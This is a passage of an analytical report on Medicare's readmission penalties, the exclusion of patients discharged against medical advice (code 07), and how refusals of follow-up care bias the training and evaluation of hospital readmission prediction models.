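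Medicare measures a hospital's readmissions after stays for six conditions and operations: heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. It excludes certain stays, including all those with code 07, which means the patient left against medical advice. For each remaining stay, called an index admission, Medicare checks whether the patient had an unplanned return to any hospital within 30 days. A statistical model estimates how many returns to expect given how ill the patients were. A hospital with more returns than expected can lose up to 3% of its basic Medicare payments.

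HHS OIG reports that Medicare excludes these patients because hospitals often have no opportunity to deliver full care to them and prepare them for discharge. That reasoning makes more sense for a patient who pulls out his drip and leaves on the second day than for one who finishes her treatment, helps plan her discharge and disagrees with one part of the plan.

In a hypothetical case, two 80-year-old women with heart failure are treated at different hospitals. Both have finished treatment but are unsteady, and their doctors recommend three weeks in a nursing facility. Both refuse and go home on 1 March with the same prescriptions and appointments. Both return on 11 March, short of breath. Hospital A codes its patient's first stay as 01, and Hospital B codes its patient's first stay as 07. Each hospital also had 200 other heart failure stays, 40 of which led to a readmission.

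| | Hospital A (code 01) | Hospital B (code 07) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays counted | 201 | 200 |
| Readmissions counted | 41 | 40 |
| Readmission rate | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| Rate if she had not come back | 19.9% | 20.0% |

Discharge code 07, for patients who leave against medical advice, removes those patients from a hospital's readmission rate. This lowers the rate only if they return more often than the other patients. They usually do, about twice as often as patients discharged home.

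Some calculations still include a stay coded as a discharge against advice. If a patient goes home normally on 1 March, returns on 10 March and then leaves against advice, her return counts as a readmission after the first discharge.

Medicare also still pays Hospital B in full for the first stay if the hospital uses code 07. The American Medical Association's *Do Medicare and other payers deny payment for hospital services* reports no evidence that any insurer refuses to pay solely because a patient left against advice. Sending the woman to a nursing facility could have brought the hospital less money, since Medicare sometimes pays a lower daily rate when a patient goes to post-acute care.

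### How much the exclusion can change a hospital's figures

HHS OIG warns that excluding patients who leave against medical advice "could inflate" hospitals' quality ratings. The effect on readmission rates is probably small at present. If 1% of patients leave this way and 34.6% of them return, compared with 16.2% of other patients, excluding them lowers the hospital's rate by about 0.2 percentage points. With the same return rates, the reduction would be about 0.4 points at the lowest-rated hospitals, where almost 2% of patients leave against advice, and 0.1 points at the highest-rated.

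The effect would be larger if hospitals also used code 07 for patients who refuse care after discharge. In the Philadelphia and New York study of post-acute care, 85 of the 495 patients (17.2%) returned within 30 days. If the hospitals could have excluded all 139 refusers, the rate would have been 15.7%. That is a drop of nearly 1.5 points without preventing any readmissions, and more than half of what Kaiser's programme achieved among the patients it flagged. Medicare's adjustment for illness would not cancel the gain. The refusers looked healthier than the patients who accepted care, so excluding them would raise the average number of returns Medicare expects per patient.

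The programme will soon cover more patients. *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the latest payment rule from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announces a new measure of readmissions after sepsis. Hospitals will get confidential estimates of how the measure would affect their payments in the 2028 and 2029 programme years, and the measure will count towards penalties from 2030. The summary mentions no change to how code 07 is treated.

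According to CMS's *Summary of Technical Expert Panel (TEP)* (2025), a Yale group designed the sepsis measure to match the existing readmission measures, so the measure will probably exclude code 07 stays too. The group's model for estimating expected readmissions uses 161 variables and has an AUC of 0.65, which the group describes as comparable to that of other readmission measures. Medicare therefore judges hospitals against a model that ranks patients no better than many of the models hospitals use.

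HealthLeaders reports that CMS is also going ahead with plans to include Medicare Advantage patients in the programme's calculations. Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, now covers more than half of Medicare patients.

### Whether the penalties have changed what hospitals record

In 2019 Eberechukwu Onukwugha and David Alfandre, the physician who has questioned the "against medical advice" label, reported that discharges with that label were increasing for the conditions the HRRP targets. Hospitals could have been using the code to avoid penalties, but patients of all kinds could also have been leaving more often.

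The Medicare data give some support to the second explanation. HHS OIG found that between 2006 and 2019 the rate of leaving against advice rose by 204% in stays for male reproductive conditions, 156% for female reproductive conditions and 114% for hormonal, nutritional and metabolic ones. The HRRP covers none of these. But a hospital that starts using the code more freely may do so for all its patients, so increases outside the programme do not rule out an effect of the penalties.

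Onukwugha, Gandhi and Alfandre (2021), in *Adverse Discharge Outcomes Associated With the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, used an interrupted time series, which tests whether a trend changes direction after a particular event. They calculated the monthly rate of leaving against advice from January 2006 to December 2015, using nearly 1.1 million discharges of commercially insured people aged 18 to 64. They looked for changes in April 2010, just after the HRRP became law, and in October 2012, when penalties began.

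The rate had been falling until April 2010, when the trend turned upwards by 0.10 departures per 1,000 discharges per month (0.06 to 0.13). Over the 30 months before penalties began, that would add up to about 3 extra departures per 1,000 discharges. The trend did not clearly change again when the penalties began (−0.04, interval −0.08 to 0.002).

Medicare based the first penalties on stays between July 2008 and June 2011, so hospitals had a reason to act as soon as the law passed. The lack of a further rise in October 2012 is therefore consistent with hospitals responding to money.

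A more serious difficulty is that the study's patients did not count towards the penalties, because they were under 65 and had commercial insurance. The HRRP could have affected them only indirectly, for example if hospitals changed their practice for everyone. In 2010, the law that created the HRRP also let young adults stay on their parents' insurance until they turned 26, which brought more people into the study from an age group that often leaves against advice. A comparison with hospitals exempt from the HRRP, such as small rural "critical access" hospitals, could help separate these explanations.

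The study also can't show whether more patients left against medical advice or staff just recorded more departures that way. Onukwugha and colleagues suggest only a potential relationship with the HRRP, which seems about right, because the incentive is clear but the evidence that hospitals have acted on it is weak.

### The case for using the code more widely

In *Leaving Against Medical Advice*, Ronald Hirsch (2025) argues that hospitals use code 07 "far too infrequently". Hirsch is a physician and a vice president at R1, which helps hospitals with billing and payment, though he writes in a personal capacity. He reasons that a patient who insists on going home when doctors advise a nursing facility is acting against medical advice, and that the claim should record that. He makes the same point about someone who stops a ten-day course of antibiotics after six days.

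Much of Hirsch's argument is about fairness. In RACmonitor's *Revisiting Designating Patient Discharge as AMA*, he writes that most readmissions result from things hospitals cannot control, such as expensive medicines, poor access to food and insurers' delays in approving care. The trials of readmission programmes partly support him, since even well-staffed programmes often failed to reduce readmissions. He also points out that many hospitals are struggling to stay open.

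Hirsch does not want hospitals to punish patients for refusing. He says doctors used to go along with plans they disliked because they believed a patient who left against advice could not receive prescriptions or home care. He recommends "collegial" discharges, in which the doctor records the disagreement and still arranges everything the patient will accept.

Private insurers give hospitals a further reason to use code 07. Traditional Medicare pays for a second stay and may later penalise the hospital, but Hirsch says many private plans refuse to pay for the second stay or combine both stays into one claim. They make an exception if the first stay has code 07, so the code can determine whether the hospital is paid separately for the second stay.

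Hirsch describes a patient whose Medicare Advantage plan refuses to pay for a nursing facility. She goes home with home health care, falls a week later and breaks her hip, and the plan tells the hospital to combine the two stays. He thinks the hospital could properly have coded the first stay as 07, because the discharge went against the doctor's judgement.

At least one health system, a large West Coast organisation, has begun to follow his advice. Its vice president of care management emailed him that it was using the designation more widely, with strong support from its legal, risk and ethics teams. She said many of its doctors had felt compelled to order discharges they thought unsafe, and worried that the orders implied they agreed. RACmonitor does not name the organisation or give any figures, so it is unclear how much its coding or readmission rate changed.

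The same executive asked whether a hospital could change the code later if a patient agreed to a plan and then abandoned it. Hirsch could not get an answer from CMS and concludes that each hospital must decide for itself.

| What happened | Who turned down the care | Hirsch's view of code 07 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors advise a nursing facility and the patient goes home instead | Patient | Appropriate |
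| Doctors request a facility and the insurer refuses to pay | Insurer | Appropriate |
| The patient accepts home health care, then turns the nurse away | Patient, after discharge | Undecided |
| The patient enters a facility, dislikes it and goes home | Patient, after discharge | Undecided |

### The lack of a federal standard

Hirsch can make this argument because no federal rule defines when code 07 applies, and CMS leaves the decision to clinical judgement. Four private organisations inspect about 90% of acute-care hospitals for compliance with Medicare's conditions, and HHS OIG found no inspection steps specific to patients who leave against medical advice.

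The claims show little about why a hospital used the code. Hospitals can add a second code to record that a treatment did not take place and whether that was the patient's decision, but they did so for only about 23% of departures against advice. From the other claims, an auditor could not tell a patient who left during treatment from one who finished treatment and refused a nursing facility.

Hirsch's argument is most plausible for the patient who refuses a facility. She rejected medical advice, and a careful record of that is useful. But Medicare excludes stays that end against medical advice because the hospital had no chance to finish its work, and in her case it had that chance. Part of that work is offering a plan the patient can accept. Hirsch's antibiotics example shows how broadly the argument could apply. Many patients skip some part of what their doctors recommend, and if hospitals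 could exclude them all, the HRRP would measure readmissions mainly among people who follow every instruction.

The case is much weaker when an insurer refuses to pay. The patient may have wanted the nursing facility as much as her doctors did, yet her record would say she left against advice. Clinicians often treat such a record as a warning sign, so her insurer's decision could count against her the next time she needs care. Arranging full follow-up care would avoid some of the harm, but the label would stay on her record.

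Changing codes after discharge carries a different risk, because a hospital could assign code 07 only to patients who come back. A hospital that assigns the code on the day a patient leaves does not know whether she will return, and if she doesn't, the code will slightly raise its readmission rate. Suppose 20 patients refuse the home nurse and four of them are readmitted. Recoding only those four would remove four readmissions and leave 16 successes in the count. Hirsch does not propose this, but a rule that allowed later changes would need to prevent it.

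His complaint about penalties for events that hospitals cannot control is reasonable. But letting each hospital decide which refusals to exclude is a poor solution, because readmission rates would then partly reflect hospitals' coding policies. If Medicare thinks hospitals should not be penalized when patients who refuse a nursing facility are readmitted, it could define that refusal and exclude those cases at every hospital.

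### How a flag could make a refusal easier to exclude

A readmission model could make code 07 easier to justify. This is an inference from how the models and the payment rules work, since no published account describes a hospital using a model in this way.

A flag can prompt doctors to give advice they would not otherwise have given. If staff record the risk score, their recommendation of a nursing facility and the patient's refusal, they create the documentation that a hospital following Hirsch's advice would need to support code 07.

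A hospital also gains more from excluding flagged patients than unflagged ones. If patients who refuse care return at the rates in the Singapore study of LACE, excluding 100 flagged refusers would remove about 18 readmissions from the count, compared with about five for 100 unflagged refusers.

If the invented patient from the LACE example came in with heart failure and has traditional Medicare, her return would normally count towards the HRRP, but not if she turns down the two extra days and the hospital uses code 07. A hospital could therefore benefit from recommending care that it expects patients to refuse, even if no doctor intends this.

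Comparing patients just above and just below the model's threshold could also reveal this. If code 07 were more common just above the threshold, but both groups had similar stays and completed similar treatment before leaving, the flag would probably be changing the coding rather than the patients' behaviour.

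## Measuring a model when some patients refuse

Hospitals can use code 07 to keep some patients who refuse care out of their readmission rates. Researchers often leave the same patients out of the data they use to build readmission models.

### Patients missing from the training data

Two models from the Dallas area follow the usual practice of excluding patients who left against medical advice. Amarasingham, Velasco and colleagues (2015), in *Electronic medical record-based multicondition models*, used the records of 39,604 patients at seven hospitals. Nguyen, Makam and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting All-Cause Readmissions Using Electronic Health Record Data From the Entire Hospitalization*, used 32,922 stays at six. After the exclusion, both teams split the remaining patients in half, using one half to build the model and the other to test it. Their AUCs for readmission, 0.68 and 0.69,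 therefore measure performance only among patients who stayed until their doctors discharged them.

*A predictive analytics approach to reducing avoidable hospital readmission* (2014), which studied patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, explains that the excluded patients did not complete their planned treatment, so their cases "do not represent a quality-of-care signal". That is a fair reason to leave them out when grading hospitals, and Medicare's reasoning is similar, but it is a poor reason to leave them out when predicting who will come back.

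Medicare's rules have nevertheless spread into prediction research. In *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, Havranek, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Medicare's criteria to select 200,799 Swiss hospital stays. *Neighborhood socioeconomic deprivation, healthcare access, and 30-day mortality and readmission*, a study of sepsis and critical illness, used similar criteria. It excluded patients who left against medical advice when analyzing readmissions, but lists no such exclusion for its analysis of deaths.

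Removing patients who leave early hardly changes a model's overall accuracy, because they are few. At the rates Tan and colleagues found, they account for about 2.6% of all readmissions. But a model built only on patients who stayed might predict a readmission rate near 12% for those who left, when 21% of them return. The usual inputs probably would not correct this, since patients who left still had twice the odds of readmission after adjustment for those inputs. The problem would be much bigger at the Vancouver hospital where patients left early in about one in six stays.

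A live model also has to score these patients before anyone knows that they will leave, which is why *Scalable and accurate deep learning for electronic health records* (2018) kept them in its data. Two recent papers do not list them among their exclusions. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used 617,841 discharges from Mayo Clinic hospitals, and *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 40,971 from a hospital in Taiwan. Keeping these patients is better than dropping them, but a hospital would also need a separate accuracy figure for them, because a group this small has little influence on the overall AUC.

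Excluding only some of the patients who leave against medical advice could be worse than excluding them all. *Developing a Real-Time Prediction Model for Medicine Service 30-Day Readmissions* (2020), which describes a model from a Boston teaching hospital, reports excluding "patients readmitted after leaving against medical advice". Read literally, this removes only the patients who came back. If 21 of every 100 patients who leave against advice return, the data would contain the other 79 and show no readmissions among them. The model could then learn that similar people, such as younger patients with addictions, have an unusually low risk of readmission. The wording may just be loose, but anyone who wants to use the model should check which patients were excluded.

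Patients who finish their stay and then refuse a home nurse create a different problem, because they usually remain in the training data but nothing there marks them as having refused.

### How past care hides risk

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients and its model flags 200 of them. Without extra care, 50 of the 200 (25%) would return within 30 days. The hospital offers home visits to all 200, and 60 (30%) refuse, close to the 28% refusal rate in the Philadelphia and New York study. The visits cut the risk of return by a fifth for anyone who accepts them.

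If refusers and acceptors started with the same risk, 15 of the 60 refusers return. Among the 140 acceptors, the visits reduce the number of returns from 35 to 28. The hospital's records therefore show 43 readmissions among the 200 flagged patients, or 21.5%. In general,

recorded risk = uptake × risk with care + (1 − uptake) × risk without care

which here is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 25%. A model trained on these records would learn that such patients have a 21.5% risk, which is too high for those who accept the visits and too low for those who refuse. The 17% that LACE gives the invented 74-year-old has the same weakness. It comes from Ontario patients who went home with varying amounts of help, so it cannot tell her the risk of going home with none.

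The error can grow when a hospital updates its model. If this hospital retrains on its own records and flags patients whose predicted risk is above 22%, the new model will no longer flag patients like these. Their visits will stop, and 50 of every 200 will again return to the hospital. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh named the problem in the title of their 2019 paper, *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...*. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) cites that paper among several warnings that a model's performance may decline because clinicians act on it.

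One model can also distort the data for another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a study with the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai that examined how models in use affect the later performance of "those and other models". The researchers recommend tracking which patients' care a prediction influenced. For a readmission model, that record would need to show both whether staff offered the care and whether the patient accepted it.

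The opposite loop is more dangerous. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates it with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung machine for patients with at least 10%. The patient does not get the machine and dies. When the hospital retrains the model, that death further lowers the predicted chance of survival for the next such patient.

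Telling the model which patients received home care doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because hospitals tend to arrange home care for people they are already worried about. Among the patients in the data Nguyen and colleagues used to build their model, 14.7% of those sent home with home health care were readmitted, compared with 11.9% of those sent home without it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that a model given the treatment as an input often learns to associate it with higher risk.

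The models from Havranek and colleagues and from Po and colleagues both use discharge destination as an input. If a model assigns higher risk to patients discharged with home care, a patient who refuses the nurse has her destination changed from "home with services" to "home", and her predicted risk falls even though her health is the same and she now has less help.

### Which patients refuse

The figure of 43 readmissions is based on the assumption that refusers have average risk (case A in the table below). In case B, the refusers are the sicker patients, and they include 24 of the 50 people who would have returned without help. The visits are as effective as before, but they reach only the other 26, so they prevent 5.2 readmissions on average instead of 7.

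| 200 flagged patients | Everyone accepts | Case A: refusers have average risk | Case B: refusers have higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who refuse | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Refusers who return | None | 15 (25%) | 24 (40%) |
| Acceptors who would return without care | 50 of 200 | 35 of 140 | 26 of 140 |
| Acceptors who return despite care | 40 (20%) | 28 (20%) | 20.8 (14.9%) |
| Readmissions avoided | 10 | 7 | 5.2 |
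| Gap between refusers and acceptors | None | 5 points | 25 points |
| Actual reduction in acceptors' risk | 5 points | 5 points | 3.7 points |

Comparing acceptors with refusers gives the right answer only in case A. In case B, a hospital would see readmission rates of 14.9% among acceptors and 40% among refusers, and might conclude that the visits lowered risk by 25 percentage points, almost seven times their actual effect.

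Comparing acceptors with refusers can also make helpful visits look harmful. Suppose the refusers are right that they need no help, and only 6 of the 60 would return. The visits then prevent 8.8 readmissions, the best result so far with 60 refusals, but 25% of acceptors return compared with 10% of refusers.

In case B, refusers would return to hospital about twice as often as acceptors even if nobody had a visit. That is a larger gap than most of the published evidence shows. In the Danish trial, people who declined to take part returned about 1.6 times as often as participants over six months. But the Danish refusers who said they were too ill did badly, so a hospital cannot assume that it is in case A.

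The timing of care adds another bias, which also affected the private Medicare study of home health care. Patients who return to hospital before a service can reach them are counted as not having received it. Nowak, Mahajan and colleagues call the result a "phantom effect".

The Mayo Clinic figures suggest how large this bias could be. Alkayali and colleagues found that 7.6% of discharges led to a readmission within 7 days and 16.3% within 30. Suppose 1,000 patients have those risks, 700 agree to a visit at the end of the first week, 300 refuse, and the visit has no effect. About 53 of those who agreed are readmitted before the visit. Of the 647 who get the visit, 61 (9%) are readmitted later in the month. The 353 who do not get it include the 53 readmitted early, so 102 of them (29%) are readmitted within the month. The visit would therefore appear to cut readmissions by about two-thirds,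 even though it has no effect.

To avoid this, researchers should group patients by what they decided when staff offered care. This removes the timing bias, but not the difference between people who accept care and people who refuse it.

### The effect of the offer and the effect of the care

Randomising the offer deals with both biases. Suppose the hospital makes the offer to 200 flagged patients chosen at random and gives usual care to another 200. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcome between everyone assigned the offer and everyone not assigned it, whether or not they accepted:

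intention-to-treat effect = P(return | no offer) − P(return | offer)

In case B, 50 of the 200 patients without the offer return (25%), compared with 44.8 of the 200 with it (22.4%). The intention-to-treat effect is 2.6 percentage points. It combines the effect on the 70% who accepted with the effect on the 30% who refused. If an offer changes nothing for people who refuse it, the whole 2.6 points come from the acceptors, so

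effect among acceptors = intention-to-treat effect ÷ uptake

This gives 2.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3.7 points, which matches the actual reduction in the table. The method doesn't require knowing how sick the refusers were.

A hospital deciding whether to pay for the programme needs the first figure, because it will have to make 200 offers to prevent about five readmissions. The second figure is for a patient deciding whether to let the nurse in. Neither figure measures how much the refusers would have benefited. If visits would also have cut their risk by a fifth, visiting the 60 refusers in case B would have prevented 4.8 readmissions. A trial cannot check that assumption, because the refusers never have a visit.

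Dividing by uptake requires several assumptions, most importantly that the offer has no effect on patients who refuse it. A nurse who explains the visits may also mention which symptoms are dangerous, and a patient could refuse the visits but remember the advice. If the conversation alone lowered refusers' risk by two points in case B, the intention-to-treat effect would be 3.2 points, and the estimated effect of the visits would be 4.6 points instead of 3.7. An offer could also do harm, for instance if a patient who felt pressured became reluctant to call the hospital when she got worse. The calculation would then underestimate the benefit of the visits.

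The formula also assumes that nobody in the comparison group gets the same care. If 10% of that group arrange equivalent visits elsewhere, the hospital should divide by the difference in uptake, 0.6. The result then applies to people whose care the offer changed. The formula further assumes that one patient's offer doesn't affect another patient. This assumption fails if nurses use the time freed by refusals to help patients in the comparison group.

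Researchers also have to decide what counts as acceptance. In the SWIFT trial, all 90 patients assigned to the visits had signed a consent form, but only 62 had a visit. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the trial's groups by the share who signed gives an estimate about a third smaller than dividing it by the share who had a visit. The second method better estimates the effect of a visit, provided that signing alone had no effect.

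Dividing by a low uptake also magnifies uncertainty. In Charlotte, about a quarter of the referred patients took part, so the division multiplies both the estimated effect and its margin of error by about four. Refusals also make any effect harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1,100 flagged patients in each group if everyone accepted the visits, about 2,300 in case A, and about 4,200 in case B. The Charlotte trial had fewer than 950 in each group.

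Such a trial tests whether the visits help flagged patients, but not whether having the model helps, since a hospital without one might have offered visits to much the same people. To test the model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some clinicians have access to it and others do not. In case B, avoiding 5.2 readmissions among 1,000 discharges is a difference of only about half a percentage point. If another 80 of the 800 unflagged patients return, the trial would need roughly 65,000 discharges in each group, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. That is too many for a single hospital, though a large hospital network could run the trial.

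### Accuracy after a model goes live

Hospitals more often check whether a model remains accurate, which is cheaper but can be misleading. The AUC of a model that only flags patients or leaves them unflagged is the average of two shares: the share of readmitted patients whom it flagged, and the share of all other patients whom it left unflagged. With 80 readmissions among the unflagged patients, the invented model gives these results:

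| What flagged patients do | Readmissions among all 1,000 | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody accepts the visits | 130 | 0.606 |
| Case B | 124.8 | 0.591 |
| Case A | 123 | 0.585 |
| Everybody accepts the visits | 120 | 0.576 |

The model flags the same people in every row, but it appears most accurate when every patient refuses, because then no follow-up care prevents the readmissions it predicted. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would therefore rate it highest when the programme had no effect.

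AUC can also fall when readmissions rise. Suppose a second hospital used to visit all 1,000 patients and now visits only the 200 flagged ones, all of whom accept. Its AUC falls from 0.603 to 0.576. Of the 800 unflagged patients, who no longer get visits, 80 return instead of 64. This hospital ends up with the same AUC as the first, even though the first prevented 10 readmissions and this one caused 16.

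van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result in the 2025 journal version of their paper. They consider a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one and now treats only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. When the predicted event is a bad one, such as a readmission, a fall in AUC means that the change helped if the hospital used to treat no one, and that it did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone. A rise in AUC means the reverse. Their proof covers a model with a single yes-or-no input and assumes that patients always get the treatment the rule assigns. Real hospitals, where some patients already had visits and others refuse them, are messier, so the direction of the AUC is a clue at most.

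A model can even do harm while appearing to improve. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of its side effects. It uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC rises. A readmission programme could cause similar harm if staff stopped offering visits to people they expected to refuse. Those patients would be readmitted more often, which could make the model look more accurate.

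Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, has the same problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment did not change or the changes did not affect outcomes. If the invented model predicts 25% and 25% of flagged patients still return after launch, the visits may not work, or perhaps nobody accepted them. If only 21.5% return, the model appears to overestimate risk, even though the rate fell because the hospital prevented seven readmissions.

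Ansari and colleagues have worked out a correction for the bias that treatment introduces into a model's measured performance. In their simulations with a published hospital model, measured AUC dropped as more patients received help and as that help worked better, though the model's true accuracy had not changed. In further simulations, a 16-point rise in the share of patients treated biased the measured share of events caught by about 40%, and the measured share of flagged patients who had the event by about 65%. To correct for this, they estimate the effect of treatment among those treated and multiply it by the share of patients treated. If some patients were already being treated before the model's launch, they subtract the same product for that period.

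In case B, the visits lowered risk by 3.7 points among the 14% of all patients who had them, which averages out to 0.52 points across all 1,000. Dividing by the 20% of patients who were flagged gives 2.6 points, and adding that to the recorded 22.4% gives the true 25%. A hospital that counted all 200 offers as treatment would get 26.1%, so the correction depends on recording who took up the care. It also depends on a sound estimate of what the visits do, which the hospital could not get from the 25-point gap between refusers and acceptors.

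Another solution is to hide the score for some patients at random and check the model's accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues object that this may deprive patients of help once the model has become part of normal care. This objection is weaker for readmission models, because most randomised trials of the programmes they trigger have shown no clear benefit.

Hospitals can avoid the difficulty before launch. Po and colleagues propose a silent run, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the results. In a silent run of the invented model, the hospital would count all 50 readmissions among the flagged patients. It would not learn how many patients would refuse the visits, because it would not have offered any.

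### Net benefit when some patients refuse

The AUC does not show whether a flag is worth acting on. Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of a method called decision curve analysis, weighs the patients whom a model rightly flags against those it wrongly flags:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of flagged patients who would return without help, FP is the number of flagged patients who would not, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which the hospital thinks the care is worth giving. At p = 0.2, the weight p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the hospital accepts four unneeded sets of visits for each set given to a patient who would have returned.

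The invented model has 50 true positives and 150 false positives among 1,000 patients. Its net benefit is 0.05 − 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0125. This equals the benefit of correctly flagging 12.5 patients per 1,000 with no false alarms.

The standard formula assumes that a flag leads to care. As an illustration, and not an established method, it can be recalculated by counting only the patients who accept:

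| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts | 50 | 150 | 0.0125 |
| Case A, acceptors only | 35 | 105 | 0.00875 |
| Case B, acceptors only | 26 | 114 | −0.0025 |

In case A, net benefit falls by 30%, in line with the refusals. In case B, it falls below zero because only 18.6% of the patients who accept visits would have been readmitted without them, and the hospital had decided that visits were not worth giving below a 20% risk of readmission. By that standard, the hospital would do better to offer no visits.

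The visits still prevent 5.2 readmissions, so the negative result does not mean that they harm anyone. The result also depends on the threshold. If the hospital thought visits worthwhile at a risk of 15%, net benefit in case B would be positive, at about 0.006. The adaptation also leaves out the time spent on refused offers. A nurse may spend 20 minutes explaining the visits to someone who says no, and a fuller calculation would subtract something for each of the 60 conversations.

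Researchers have published more on limited staff than on limited uptake. Alkayali and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital could help only the 5%, 10% or 20% of patients at highest risk. Among the 20% at highest risk, 43.1% would return within 30 days. Assuming that care prevents a fifth of readmissions, the hospital would need to treat 11.6 of these patients to prevent one readmission. If it could help only the top 5%, it would need to treat 6.7.

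These calculations do not account for refusal. If 30% of patients refused and had average risk, treating 11.6 patients would take about 17 offers. In the invented hospital, avoiding one readmission takes 20 offers if everyone accepts, 29 in case A and 38 in case B. The assumed reduction of a fifth, which Alkayali and colleagues describe as hypothetical, comes from meta-analyses of the association between outpatient follow-up and readmission. If the underlying studies compared patients who attended follow-up with patients who did not, the phantom effect could have inflated that estimate.

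Po and colleagues found that their model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, at every threshold from 5% to 50%. They call this potential decision support, not proof that using the model would help. They also could not separate planned from unplanned returns in their data. Patients whose first stay was labelled as a planned admission or discharge came back 74% of the time, presumably often for scheduled treatment. Net benefit counts each of these returns as a success for the model, though a home visit would not and should not prevent a scheduled return. When Po and colleagues left these patients out and rebuilt the model, its AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.726.

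### What an evaluation should report

A readmission rate and an AUC are not enough to tell case A from case B. An evaluation of a model in use should also report the following:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Offers made to flagged and unflagged patients | A flag that leads to no offer cannot help anyone |
| Refusals, counted separately from patients whom staff could not reach | Better phone numbers can fix one problem but not the other |
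| Reasons for refusing | "Too ill" and "feels well" suggest very different risks |
| Departures against medical advice, with and without a flag | These patients may drop out of both the model's data and the hospital's readmission rate |
| Days in hospital, including the first stay | A longer first stay can cancel the days saved by fewer readmissions |
| Deaths, wherever they happen | A patient who dies at home is never readmitted |
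| Burden, as patients themselves describe it | Most people who accept the care would not have returned anyway |

A slightly longer first stay can cancel the hospital days saved by avoiding readmissions. If an average readmission lasts five days, the 5.2 readmissions avoided in case B save 26 days in hospital. Keeping each of the 140 acceptors in hospital four and a half hours longer during the first stay would cancel that saving.

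The burden on patients can be large compared with the gain. In case B, about 27 people accept visits for each readmission avoided. If each had 7.6 home visits, the average in Camden, that would be about 200 visits. Some patients would be glad of the company and others would find the visits tiring, so researchers need to ask them. Po and colleagues recommend asking patients and caregivers for feedback on how staff explain risk and on whether remote monitoring is acceptable, but only once a hospital plans to use the model.

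Current reporting guidelines cover parts of this list, depending on the type of study. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that build or test prediction models. These studies don't have to offer anyone care, so authors can follow the guideline without mentioning refusal. Alkayali and colleagues followed it but still assumed, when estimating benefit, that every selected patient receives the care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise existing guidance on validating models for concentrating on AUC and calibration, and find the same emphasis in US and European drug regulators' plans for monitoring medical software after launch.

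DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support systems, when clinicians first use them with real patients. It suits a hospital's first months with a readmission model, when a study could record offers and refusals before anyone designs a large trial. But a system's users are usually clinicians, so if a nurse followed every recommendation and made all 200 offers, a report on how staff used the model would show perfect adherence even if 60 patients refused.

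CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting randomised trials of AI systems, comes closest to what is needed. It extends the general CONSORT guideline, whose standard flow diagram shows how many people in each group did not receive the care assigned to them, and why. A trial of the invented programme would therefore have to account for its 60 refusers. The researchers would still have to decide to measure burden, days in hospital and departures against advice, because a guideline for all AI trials cannot specify the outcomes that matter for home visits. They should also publish the refusers' readmission rate, which would show whether the hospital was closer to case A or case B.

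## Designing models and offers that allow for refusal

Hospitals that can offer home visits to only some of their patients usually start with those at highest risk. To prevent as many readmissions as possible, a hospital should also consider how likely each patient is to accept the visits and how much they would lower her risk if she did.

### Ranking patients by expected benefit

If an offer changes nothing for people who refuse it, then

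benefit per offer = chance of acceptance × fall in risk among those who accept

Suppose a hospital can approach either of two groups:

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of readmission without the care | 40% | 25% |
| Fall in risk with the care | 4 points | 5 points |
| Patients who accept | 40% | 80% |
| Readmissions avoided per 100 offers | 1.6 | 4 |

Ranking by risk puts the first group at the top, even though offers to the second group prevent two and a half times as many readmissions.

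Counting offers exaggerates the difference between the groups, because a refusal takes much less staff time than a course of care. Suppose each offer takes a nurse 20 minutes and the care takes four hours. Making 100 offers to the higher-risk group and caring for the 40 who accept takes 193 hours, or about 121 hours for each readmission avoided. For the lower-risk group, it takes about 88 hours. The higher-risk group therefore needs 1.4 times as many hours per readmission avoided, mostly because its risk falls less.

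When a patient refuses a follow-up phone call, the nurse can move on to the next patient, so the hospital has little reason to put likely refusers at the bottom of the list. Orlowski, Snow and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the impactibility gap in population health management*, argue that resources set aside for patients who refuse cannot go to someone else. That may be true of a reserved place in a clinic, but not of a list of phone calls.

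### Estimating who will benefit

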